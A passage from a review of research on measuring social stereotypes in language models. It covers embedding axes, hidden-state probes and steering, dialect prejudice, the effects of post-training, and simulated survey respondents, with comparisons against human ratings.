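Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the comparison after whitening the vectors. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. Other researchers had used it to change one feature of a model without changing the rest. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 per cent.

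A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each word has a coordinate g for general goodness, with a standard deviation of 3, and an unrelated coordinate u, with a standard deviation of 1. *Kind* and *cruel* words differ mainly in goodness, so the kindness axis points in the direction (3, 1). A word's projection on it is proportional to

3g + u

If people's kindness ratings depend only on g, this score correlates with them at 9/√82 ≈ 0.99. Whitening divides g by 3 for every word, including the words that define the axis, so the axis becomes (1, 1) and the projection is proportional to

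g/3 + u

Whitening shrinks the direction that people use most and gives an irrelevant direction the same weight. Both terms now have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation falls to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

The fall in agreement suggests that, for these words and models, the shared variation contained more meaning than error. Agreement could have risen instead, because the directions with the most variation in word2vec were strongly related to word frequency, and shrinking those should improve a score.

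However, the overlap between scales can distort measurements of social stereotypes. In the student ratings by Fiske and colleagues, elderly people scored 3.73 for warmth and 2.28 for competence, while rich people scored 3.23 and 4.29. If a model's warmth and competence scores both mainly reflected general goodness, taken here as the average of the two ratings, elderly people would score about 3.0 on both scales and rich people about 3.8. The model would then wrongly rank rich people as warmer. Its scores could still correlate well with warmth ratings across ordinary words, because most of those words are good or bad in every respect.

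### Hidden states in the middle layers

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, moved from stored embeddings to hidden states. They used all 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey, and two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each word went into four prompts, which asked the model to describe the word, define it or give associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each prompt and then over the four prompts. A semantic axis was again the average difference between ten pairs of opposites, this time without dividing each difference by its length:

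axis = (1/10) Σ (pⱼ − nⱼ)

Correlations with human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8, and the smaller model did slightly better. This range is higher than the one for token embeddings, but the studies differ in models, words and scales, so the improvement may not come from the hidden states alone. Using hidden states removes the single-token restriction, which makes the method easier to apply to social groups.

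The four prompts gave similar results, as did using the last token instead of the average. The choice of layer is less settled. Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 8 of the small model, about 30 per cent of the way through, and layer 40 of the large one, halfway through, because preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure in those layers. In a new study, researchers would have to find the right layer for their own model, ideally using different words from those on which they report the final agreement.

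### Moving a word along an axis

A correlation between hidden states and human ratings does not show that the model uses this information. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by steering, which means changing a hidden state while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. They asked the model whether it associated a word such as *piano* more with one trait or its opposite. At the chosen layer, they then replaced the word's hidden state w with

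w′ = w + 0.33 × (length of w) × f

where f is a semantic axis scaled to length 1. If *piano* starts at a right angle to the axis from ugly to beautiful, this raises its cosine with that axis from 0 to 0.33/√(1 + 0.33²) ≈ 0.31. Suppose the axis from hard to soft has a cosine of 0.3 with the beauty axis, and *piano* starts at a right angle to that one too. Its cosine with softness then rises as well, to about 0.09, although nobody has steered it towards softness.

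Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings of it on other axes, and the shift was larger when the axes pointed in more similar directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed only the hidden states of the word itself, which comes before the answer, so they did not simply push the model towards printing an answer such as *soft*.

In 2025, Kozlowski and colleagues found the same effect with token embeddings. Moving the embedding of *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to call winter kind. In the smallest Gemma model, moving a word along one axis changed the model's answers on the most closely related axis by an average of about 10 percentage points.

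Unlike a correlation, this is causal evidence that a word's position affects how the model judges it. But the intervention is strong, a third of the vector's length, and may take the hidden state outside its normal range. The 70-billion-parameter model was also about ten times less sensitive to steering than the small one, even on the axis that Kozlowski and Boutyline steered.

Researchers can steer between social groups in the same way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for credit decisions that takes the average difference between two demographic groups' hidden states, adds it to the hidden states of individual applications, and counts how many decisions change. Such a test can show whether the model's internal difference between the groups can influence a decision, but not whether that difference matches what people believe about the groups.

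### From *winter* to *immigrant*

Both studies take their survey words from a 1958 collection that psychologists chose for variety of meaning, not to represent society. Neither paper prints the list or reports separate results for words that name people. Most of the examples in the text are things, places and qualities, such as *winter*, *city*, *tornado*, *chair* and *peace*. Only *thief* and *child* name kinds of people, and neither is a typical group in stereotype research. The high correlations therefore show that the models represent what English words mean, including that thieves are bad by definition.

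Agreement is likely to be lower for social groups because they differ less from one another than *peace* does from *thief*. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.7 with ratings across all words. If the ratings of groups vary only a third as much and the score's errors stay the same size, the correlation among groups falls to

(1/3) / √((1/3)² + 1.04) ≈ 0.31

where 1.04 is the error variance that would produce 0.7 in the full set. With older word vectors, Joseph and Morgan had likewise found the best agreement on the traits where kinds of people differed most.

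Models may also handle social meaning less well than other meaning. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared how people and five models rated 766 Mandarin words. The ratings differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. The models' ratings were answers to prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

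In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) used SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, to find the words closest to the names of 87 social categories. They then used dictionaries to give each category two kinds of score. *Direction* is whether its warmth words are mostly warm or cold, and *representativeness* is how many of its words concern warmth. They used the same method to score the characteristics that Americans associated with these categories. The table shows the correlations between the model's scores and the human ones.

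| SBERT score | Human warmth direction | Human competence direction | Human warmth representativeness | Human competence representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth direction | 0.118 | 0.096 | −0.039 | 0.075 |
| Competence direction | 0.101 | 0.184 | −0.037 | 0.130 |
| Warmth representativeness | −0.282 | −0.236 | 0.390 | −0.227 |
| Competence representativeness | 0.029 | 0.008 | −0.113 | 0.217 |

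The model's warmth direction was almost as closely related to people's competence direction (0.096) as to their warmth direction (0.118), so it hardly distinguished the two. Its best result was for warmth representativeness (0.390), which fits the idea that vectors behave more like free lists than ratings.

Warmth representativeness was also negatively related to how warm people considered a group (−0.282), a stronger relationship than the model's warmth direction had. Groups that SBERT often linked to words about warmth, whether warm or cold, therefore tended to be ones that people described as cold. A researcher who ranked groups' warmth by this association alone could get the order partly backwards.

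These correlations are far below those for ordinary words, but SBERT is much smaller than current models, and reducing each vector to a list of nearby words discards information. ChatGPT's written answers matched people better in the same study, though ChatGPT is also a different model from SBERT. Using the axes and middle layers that worked for ordinary words might give better results for social groups. Testing this would require a survey of social groups and hidden states from the same models.

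### Probes for warmth and competence

A semantic axis is built from a few pairs of opposites, whereas a linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples. The probe finds the weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers that best separates, say, warm from cold. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) used probes on three models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to test whether a model's hidden states contain an impression of the person writing to it.

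Deas and McKeown asked each model to write messages from users with certain traits, such as someone "friendly and meticulous". The prompts used 131 warmth traits, 104 competence traits and their combinations, and each model wrote about 275,000 messages. They then passed the messages back through the model without the trait labels and trained separate probes for warmth and competence at each layer.

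The best warmth probes reached F1 scores of 75 to 90, and the best competence probes 75 to 85. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The scores peaked in or before the middle layers, and at most layers they were higher than those of a classifier that only counted words. When Deas and McKeown asked the models directly for their impression of the user, the answers were much less consistent with the original traits.

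Four language researchers also read pairs of messages and judged which would seem warmer or more competent to other people. Their judgments agreed well with the original traits for warmth (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for competence (0.60). This supports the labels on the messages, but it does not compare the probes' ratings of any social group with survey results. The probes measure how someone writes, and the people in the messages need not belong to a named group.

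One experiment comes closer to measuring group stereotypes. Deas and McKeown applied the probes to texts in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many African Americans, and to versions of the same texts in the English typical of white Americans. The African American Language versions scored as less competent and, to a smaller extent, less warm. The content was the same, so the difference came from the language variety.

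This is consistent with known stereotypes of Black Americans, but the training messages could also explain it. When the models wrote as "incompetent" users, they used more informal words and internet spellings, some of which are also features of African American Language. The probe may have learned to treat informal writing as incompetent, without a separate association with Black people. People who write in African American Language would get lower scores either way, but the score would measure a racial stereotype only if it reflected a direct association with the group.

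### Readable information and influential information

A probe can find information that the model barely uses. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers where probes work best with those that most affect the model's answer. The study covers three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, tested in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish.

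In one question used by Tumurchuluun and colleagues, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab by phone, and the text states that the grandson is struggling with the app. The model must answer who was uncomfortable with the phone. The researchers added either the correct answer, the grandson, or the stereotyped one, the grandfather, and trained probes on the average hidden state to tell the two versions apart. The best probes used layers in the middle of each model and had F1 scores of about 0.85 to 0.90 out of 1.

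To estimate influence, they compared two versions of a text, such as one with and one without the sentence about the grandson. For each layer they calculated

influence ≈ gradient · (hidden state in version 1 − hidden state in version 2)

The gradient measures how much the model's preference between answers changes when the hidden state in version 2 changes slightly. This influence peaked at the last layer in all three models. The layer where probes worked best was earlier by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth.

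Some of this gap is expected, because the last layer feeds directly into the answer. The probes may also have detected something other than stereotypes. In every pair, the stereotyped answer contradicted the text, so a probe that detected wrong answers would do well without any information about old people.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also split the hidden states into thousands of simpler features and switched some off one at a time, which sometimes reduced stereotyped behaviour and sometimes increased it. Between 6 and 18 per cent of the tested features had similar effects across languages, but none had similar effects across social categories such as age, disability and sexual orientation. A direction that captures stereotypes of old people may therefore not capture stereotypes of disabled people.

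These results support measuring the later layers to predict what a model will do. To estimate a society's stereotypes, a researcher needs the layer that best matches people's views of groups. Tumurchuluun and colleagues did not compare the probes or the influence estimates with human ratings, so neither can identify that layer.

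## What language models say about social groups when asked

Researchers can read a model's hidden states only if its developer releases the weights, and the developers of many popular chatbots don't release them. Some researchers instead ask the chatbot about a group and treat its answer as the measurement. They don't have to choose a layer or a token, but the answer depends on how they word the question and on what post-training has taught the model to avoid saying.

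### Lists of characteristics

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, including races, genders and occupations. Two were chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, and the third was the base version of Llama 3, which had not been post-trained as a chatbot. Nicolas and Caliskan used dictionaries to sort the answers into 14 dimensions, such as morality, ability, status, health and appearance. The 14 dimensions covered 88 to 94 per cent of the answers, while warmth and competence alone covered 54 to 63 per cent.

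They then compared the answers with free lists that people had written in an earlier study. The table shows the correlations across dimensions.

| | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each dimension comes up | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Whether groups are high or low on it | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| How positive the answers are | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The models' responses covered the same topics as people's in similar proportions, but the content often differed. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's remarks about health averaged −0.31 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.18. People who mentioned how typical a group was mostly described it as ordinary, while responses from all three models mostly described it as unusual.

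Even the correlations of 0.94 and above are weaker evidence than they look, because Nicolas and Caliskan averaged over all the groups before comparing models with people. A model could mention morality as often as people do and still attribute honesty to the wrong groups.

The two chatbots' lists were positive on average (0.19 and 0.26), while the Llama base model's were neutral (−0.03). Post-training could explain this difference, but the three models also differ in other ways.

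Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, added ChatGPT 4.5 and asked separately for personal and cultural stereotypes. Both questions produced largely the same dimensions, although some came up more often with one question than the other. Comparing dimensions does not show whether the models distinguish between the two perspectives as people do. In the experiments by Kotzur and colleagues, people rated some groups more negatively from society's perspective than from their own, and a list of dimensions would not reveal that difference.

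### Ratings

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used Fiske and colleagues' rating scales to ask 97 people and three models how warm and how competent society considers seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model ranked the groups much as people did, with women as the warmest and men as the most competent. However, people's average ratings ranged from 2 to 4, while the models' ranged only from 3 to 4. Gemini 1.5 Flash differed more from people and tended to rate the warmer groups as less competent.

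If a model adds the same amount to every rating, the ranking of the groups stays the same, so ratings are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how negatively society views any one of them. Ostrow and Lopez used only positive traits because the models often refused to rate groups on negative ones. This limits the method, since a low rating for *friendly* is not quite the same as a high rating for *hostile*.

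*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model rated people from 34 regions of China on eight traits. The models' rankings of the regions correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.94 for competence and 0.59 to 0.87 for warmth. Richer regions tended to get higher competence ratings. Similarly, Fiske and colleagues found a near-perfect link between status and perceived competence in their student ratings.

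Agreement between models is not evidence that they are right about people, because they probably learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes. Di and colleagues compared the ratings with economic data rather than a survey, so the study cannot show whether Chinese people would rank the regions the same way.

Asking a model for its own opinion is less promising. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) tested 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and several versions of Gemma 3, with standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It compared the sexism scores with the reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and the racism scores with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. Models with higher scores were not more biased in these tasks, and were sometimes less biased. Reversing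 the order of the answer options also changed many answers. Stated opinions that do not predict a model's own behaviour are a poor basis for conclusions about a society.

### Pairing words with groups

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test for eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four models based on Llama. GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. When a question about two people gave too little information to choose between them, it declined to choose 98 per cent of the time.

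Bai and colleagues gave each model two group words and a shuffled list of other words, and told it to write one of the group words after each word in the list. In one run, GPT-4 had to assign *girl* or *boy* to 14 school subjects. It assigned *girl* to five arts and humanities subjects and two sciences, and *boy* to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the stereotyped share for each group and subtracts 1:

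bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. On their scale, a score of 1 means every choice follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. When GPT-4 had to assign *black* or *white* to 16 words, it assigned *white* to all eight pleasant words and *black* to all eight unpleasant ones, a score of 1.

Writers also use the colour *black* to describe gloomy things, so part of this result may be unrelated to race. In line with this, the models showed less bias with names of African origin than with the word *black*.

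The score also reflects how consistently a model chooses, not how strong the association is. Suppose a model assigns *boy* a probability of 55 per cent for each science and *girl* 55 per cent for each arts subject. It scores 1 if it always writes the more likely word, but only about 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10 if it chooses at random in those proportions. Forced choices can turn slight preferences into complete ones in other tasks too. Di and colleagues made models choose between candidates who differed only in their home region. In 20 of 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every comparison.

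People also give very uniform answers in this kind of test. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues gave a version of it to 40 Dutch speakers in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that mixes in words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. Participants matched Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 tests they followed the stereotype for every word. Oldenhof and colleagues suspect that participants noticed what the words had in common and applied a rule. So although the test is indirect, it may not measure automatic associations, in people or in models.

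Bai and colleagues also checked whether the pairings relate to decisions and to word vectors. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision, such as choosing Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop, by about 2.7. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed.

Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's own vectors, so they used vectors from OpenAI's separate embedding models. The WEAT scores from these vectors correlated with GPT-4's pairings at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. With enough averaging, asking a model and measuring vectors can therefore give similar rankings of stereotypes by strength, but neither correlation shows that people would rank them the same way.

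### Judging a speaker by dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared short texts in African American English, also called African American Language, with texts in standard American English, without naming the speakers' social group. In some pairs, the two texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". *Nature* published the study later that year as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

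The study put texts in African American English and standard English into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. If *lazy* had a probability of 0.3 per cent after the African American English text and 0.2 per cent after the standard one, the model associated it more with the African American English speaker. The study covered twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

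Hofmann and colleagues used adjectives from the Princeton checklist studies, so they could compare the models with people from several decades. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

| | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
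| GPT-4, judging speakers by dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Across the models, the dialect judgments agreed most with the 1933 survey and less with each later one, falling close to chance for 2012. The direct answers were most similar to the 2012 survey but rarely matched any survey better than chance.

The surveys asked about Black people in general, while the models judged people who write in a stigmatised dialect, so the models have not necessarily preserved the stereotypes of the 1930s. Americans today may also judge speakers of that dialect more harshly than they judge Black people in general. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when it was in African American English. To find out whether the models are out of date or reflect a current prejudice, researchers would have to ask people today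 to judge the same texts.

Hofmann and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations, that the models are biased against all dialects or against any departure from standard English. The judgments also affected decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 62.1 per cent of standard English speakers.

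### What post-training changes

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which developers had also trained on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
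| Judging speakers by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers became much more favourable, while the dialect judgments hardly changed. Human feedback plausibly explains this difference. A rater who sees an answer calling Black people lazy will give it a low rating, and training then makes similar answers less likely when a question names the group. A question about the writer of a short text names no group, and the rater sees only one version of the text, so an unflattering answer may look like a fair judgment of what the person wrote. Raters would have to compare the answers to both versions to see the bias, and they normally have no reason to do so.

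However, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

Later models show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, by asking them yes-or-no questions about short texts. Törnberg changed only the name of the person in the text in one experiment, and only the dialect in the other.

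All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the same self-introduction was written in African American English instead of standard English, all 19 rated the writer as less hireable, by 31 points on average. Sixteen models also rated the writer as less intelligent, and the average drop across all 19 was 18 points.

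Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected the form of discrimination that is easiest to check for, since a tester only has to change the name on a job application and see whether the answer changes. This fits the feedback explanation, but Törnberg did not test the models before post-training.

The biggest dialect gap, 77 points, was for whether a text sounded professional, but a model may simply be applying the convention that people use standard English at work. The gap in perceived intelligence is better evidence of a stereotype about the speaker. Most differences between names were tiny, and only 116 of 2,964 tests were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, 17 models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less sociable, much like the competent but cold stereotype that Fiske and colleagues found.

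Post-training can also change the tone of a stereotype without removing it. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models still wrote stereotyped accounts of how African Americans grow up, but in extremely positive language. A score based on pleasant and unpleasant words would count these accounts as favourable.

### Stereotypes in stories

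Stories can also reveal associations that a model would not state as an opinion. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and the researchers recorded which other characteristics the model added. For a specified characteristic a and an added characteristic b, they calculated

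lift = share of characters with b among those with a / share of characters with b overall

If 10 per cent of all characters work in finance but 30 per cent of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. In the UK, 247 people judged whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that these people considered harmful. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial jobs. Only three linked women with administrative jobs, even though the link between gender and occupation is among the strongest in word vectors. Claude Opus, meanwhile, had scored 99.7 per cent on a standard bias test in which models answer questions about pairs of people.

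About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. This variation could be useful in a proxy for stereotypes, since stereotypes differ between societies. However, all the judges lived in the UK, and they rated how harmful the associations were, not how widely people hold them. The study therefore does not show whether a model's Italian stories reflect stereotypes in Italy.

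### Predicting how groups see things

A model can also predict how members of a group would respond to something. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) tested this with four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no established meaning.

In the first part of the study, 300 people each looked at four images and wrote down three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. In the second part, other participants predicted what members of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, would write. The study used five pairs of groups, with 300 participants for each pair. The researchers falsely told these participants that research had found differences between the two groups.

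Zhao and colleagues gave both tasks to GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. In the first, they told each model to be a member of a group, such as a Republican. In the second, they asked it the same question that the human participants received. They repeated each prompt 80 times with different amounts of randomness.

They then used a language model to guess which of the two groups each set of words came from or described. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The table shows GPT-4o mini's percentage of correct guesses.

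| Source of the words | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Extrovert or introvert | City or country person | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, own responses | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| People, predictions | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini as group member | 50.5 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, predictions | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
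| Llama as group member | 64.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, predictions | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |

The groups' actual responses were hard to tell apart: with either GPT-4o mini or Llama as the judge, between 46 and 60 per cent of guesses were correct. For people's predictions, 57 to 79 per cent were correct, so people expected bigger differences between the groups than there were. The models' predictions were much easier to tell apart than people's, although the gap between people and models depended on the judge. For men and women, Llama guessed 64 per cent correctly from people's predictions and 71 per cent from GPT-4o mini's.

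A high percentage can mean that the model expects a big difference between groups, but it can also mean that the model's answers vary too little. Suppose the words could be placed on a single scale where the averages for the two groups are 1 point apart and the answers within each group have a standard deviation of σ. If the values are normally distributed, the best possible guesser is correct with probability

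Φ(1 / 2σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With σ = 2, this is Φ(0.25) ≈ 60 per cent. With σ = 0.3, it is Φ(1.67) ≈ 95 per cent, although the average difference is the same.

The models' answers varied less than people's at every level of randomness. To see whether more information about individuals would increase the variation, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a participant's responses to three images and asked it to predict the response to a fourth. The predictions still varied less from person to person than the actual responses did.

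Zhao and colleagues only added the responses to the prompt, though they call this fine-tuning. The model's predictions then hardly differed between groups, just like people's actual responses. The paper concludes that the model still invents stereotypes, but this experiment shows a loss of variety instead.

Zhao and colleagues used sentence vectors to compare people's and models' predictions with what people had actually written. People's predictions stayed fairly close to the actual answers, while the models' predictions often moved to different subjects, which is the evidence that the models invented stereotypes. A stereotype need not be accurate, but a model used as a proxy for people's stereotypes should make the same mistakes as people, and these models made different ones.

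Both models are small, and Zhao and colleagues chose the images because people had no shared views about them. The results may not apply to groups and traits that people often write about.

### Simulated survey respondents

Models also exaggerate group differences in political opinions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) described real survey respondents to four models and asked how each person had answered. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from a survey of Americans and a survey of values in 63 countries.

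To measure how much a characteristic such as political views is related to the answers, they used

η² = variation between groups / total variation

The share of variation explained by group is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if knowing the group is enough to know the answer. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for models.

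These are extreme cases. For the American survey, the median difference between a model's η² and people's was only 3 to 10 percentage points, but it was positive for every model, and the larger models did no better than the smallest.

Here too, a loss of variety can look like an exaggerated difference. Suppose liberals average 4 and conservatives 3 on a question, and the two groups are equally large. The variation between groups is then 0.25. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.5, η² is

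0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.10

If a model gives the same two averages but its answers within each group have a standard deviation of only 0.4, η² becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16) ≈ 0.61

These invented numbers roughly reproduce the result for gender roles, even though the model's averages are exactly right. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap between groups in the share of high answers was two to four times as large in the models as in real people. With the numbers above and a normal distribution, too little variety alone would triple the gap in the share of answers above 3.5, from 26 to 79 percentage points. The study therefore shows that models make people's opinions too predictable from their group, but it doesn't show how much of this comes from wrong averages and how much from too little variety.

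Chen and colleagues compared the models with what group members think, not with what others believe about them. People also overestimate how much groups differ, as the predictions about abstract images showed. A model that overestimates these differences may therefore simulate conservatives poorly but match the popular image of them better. Testing this would require asking people to guess the survey answers too.

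The models did much better at estimating how a whole population had answered, especially when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. For the American survey, the error was 0.06–0.09 with single answers and 0.01–0.02 with probabilities.

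### Close agreement in a Dutch study

The closest match between a model and people comes from the main part of the Straattaal study. Oldenhof and colleagues had 83 people and seven models rate Straattaal and standard Dutch on six scales, such as young to old and low to high social class. The correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings ranged from 0.37 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1.

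This result probably makes the models look better than they are. Oldenhof and colleagues included only models that had knowledge of Straattaal words and associated the names in the study with ethnicity, age and gender much as people do. A model can also get a high correlation just by identifying which of the two varieties is the street language. A harder test is whether its responses differ between the varieties in the same way people's do. On this test, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. The table shows these differences on a 100-point scale for people and three of the models.

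| How much more Straattaal suggests | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a migration background | 45 | 50 | 50 | −18 |
| youth | 42 | 22 | 23 | −16 |
| low social class | 36 | 45 | 46 | −10 |
| the urban west of the country | 29 | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| a male speaker | 25 | 9 | 23 | −10 |
| a negative overall impression | 44 | 10 | 6 | −10 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude linked Straattaal to a migration background about as strongly as people did, and to low social class more strongly. But their answers showed little of people's negative impression of it. Post-training could explain this, since it discourages insults more than descriptions. Part of the gap, though, arises because the models' figures include runs in which they had to answer as Straattaal speakers, and those answers were much more positive.

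### Which answers could stand for a shared stereotype

The best candidate for measuring stereotypes by questioning a language model is to ask it how society views each group, average its ratings over several wordings, and compare the groups. This asks about the right thing, and two of the three models that Ostrow and Lopez tested ranked the groups much as people did. But they tested only seven groups, which is too few to show that the method works in general. The third model also showed a different pattern, so each model needs its own check against a survey.

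The slight preference for Black and Arab names in hiring questions suggests that post-training makes answers more positive for some groups than for others, which can distort how the groups rank. Developers probably pay most attention to groups that often face discrimination, so a model's direct answers may be least reliable for the groups that interest stereotype researchers most.

Indirect questions are less prone to this problem, and they can reveal a negative association even when the rating is favourable. They can't replace the rating, because a forced choice does not measure how strong an association is, and a judgment about a dialect may not apply to everyone in the group people associate with it.

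None of these answers shows how widely people share a stereotype. If a model rates an elderly person 2 for competence in all 80 runs, that does not mean everyone agrees, because the runs are not 80 different people. Asking the model what percentage of a population would choose each rating might work better, since Chen and colleagues got their most accurate results this way. But they asked about people's own attitudes, and none of the studies here tested such estimates for the warmth and competence of social groups.

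## Why encoded associations are called normative stereotypes

In their work on hate speech, Davani and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure what individual annotators thought of social groups, and word vectors to measure the stereotypes that society shares. They justified the vectors by describing language models as "known to encode normative social stereotypes". This claim depends on four premises:

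1. A large corpus, or collection of text, pools the words of many speakers.
2. An association that recurs across many speakers is one that they share.
3. Word vectors preserve the associations that recur.
4. A shared association about a social group is a normative stereotype.

If all four claims are true, a researcher can measure a society's stereotypes without asking anyone. The first three are factual claims about a particular corpus and set of vectors, while whether the fourth is true depends on what "normative" means.

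### Stereotypes as collective representations

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The paper builds on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of collective representations, systems of meaning that belong to a society as a whole. Questionnaires record what individuals report, so Charlesworth and colleagues look for these representations in everyday language. If gender stereotypes are collective, they should appear in very different kinds of text.

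The researchers trained separate vectors on seven English corpora with fastText, a successor to word2vec. They then used WEAT to test whether women were closer to home, the arts, reading and good things, and men to work, science, maths and bad things. The last pair reflects earlier psychological studies, which had found that people tend to associate women with good qualities. The table shows the average effect size across the four tests, with an asterisk for statistical significance.

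| Corpus | Period | Words (millions) | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children talking to parents | mostly 1970–1990 | 2.6 | 0.61* |
| Parents talking to children | mostly 1970–1990 | 5.8 | 0.44* |
| Children's books | 1820–1922 | 4.6 | 0.76* |
| Children's films and television | 1938 onwards | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Adults' telephone conversations | 1990–1991 | 3.1 | 1.02* |
| Books for adults | mostly before 1923 | 40.3 | 0.67* |
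| Films and television for adults | 1960s onwards | 2.1 | 0.32 |

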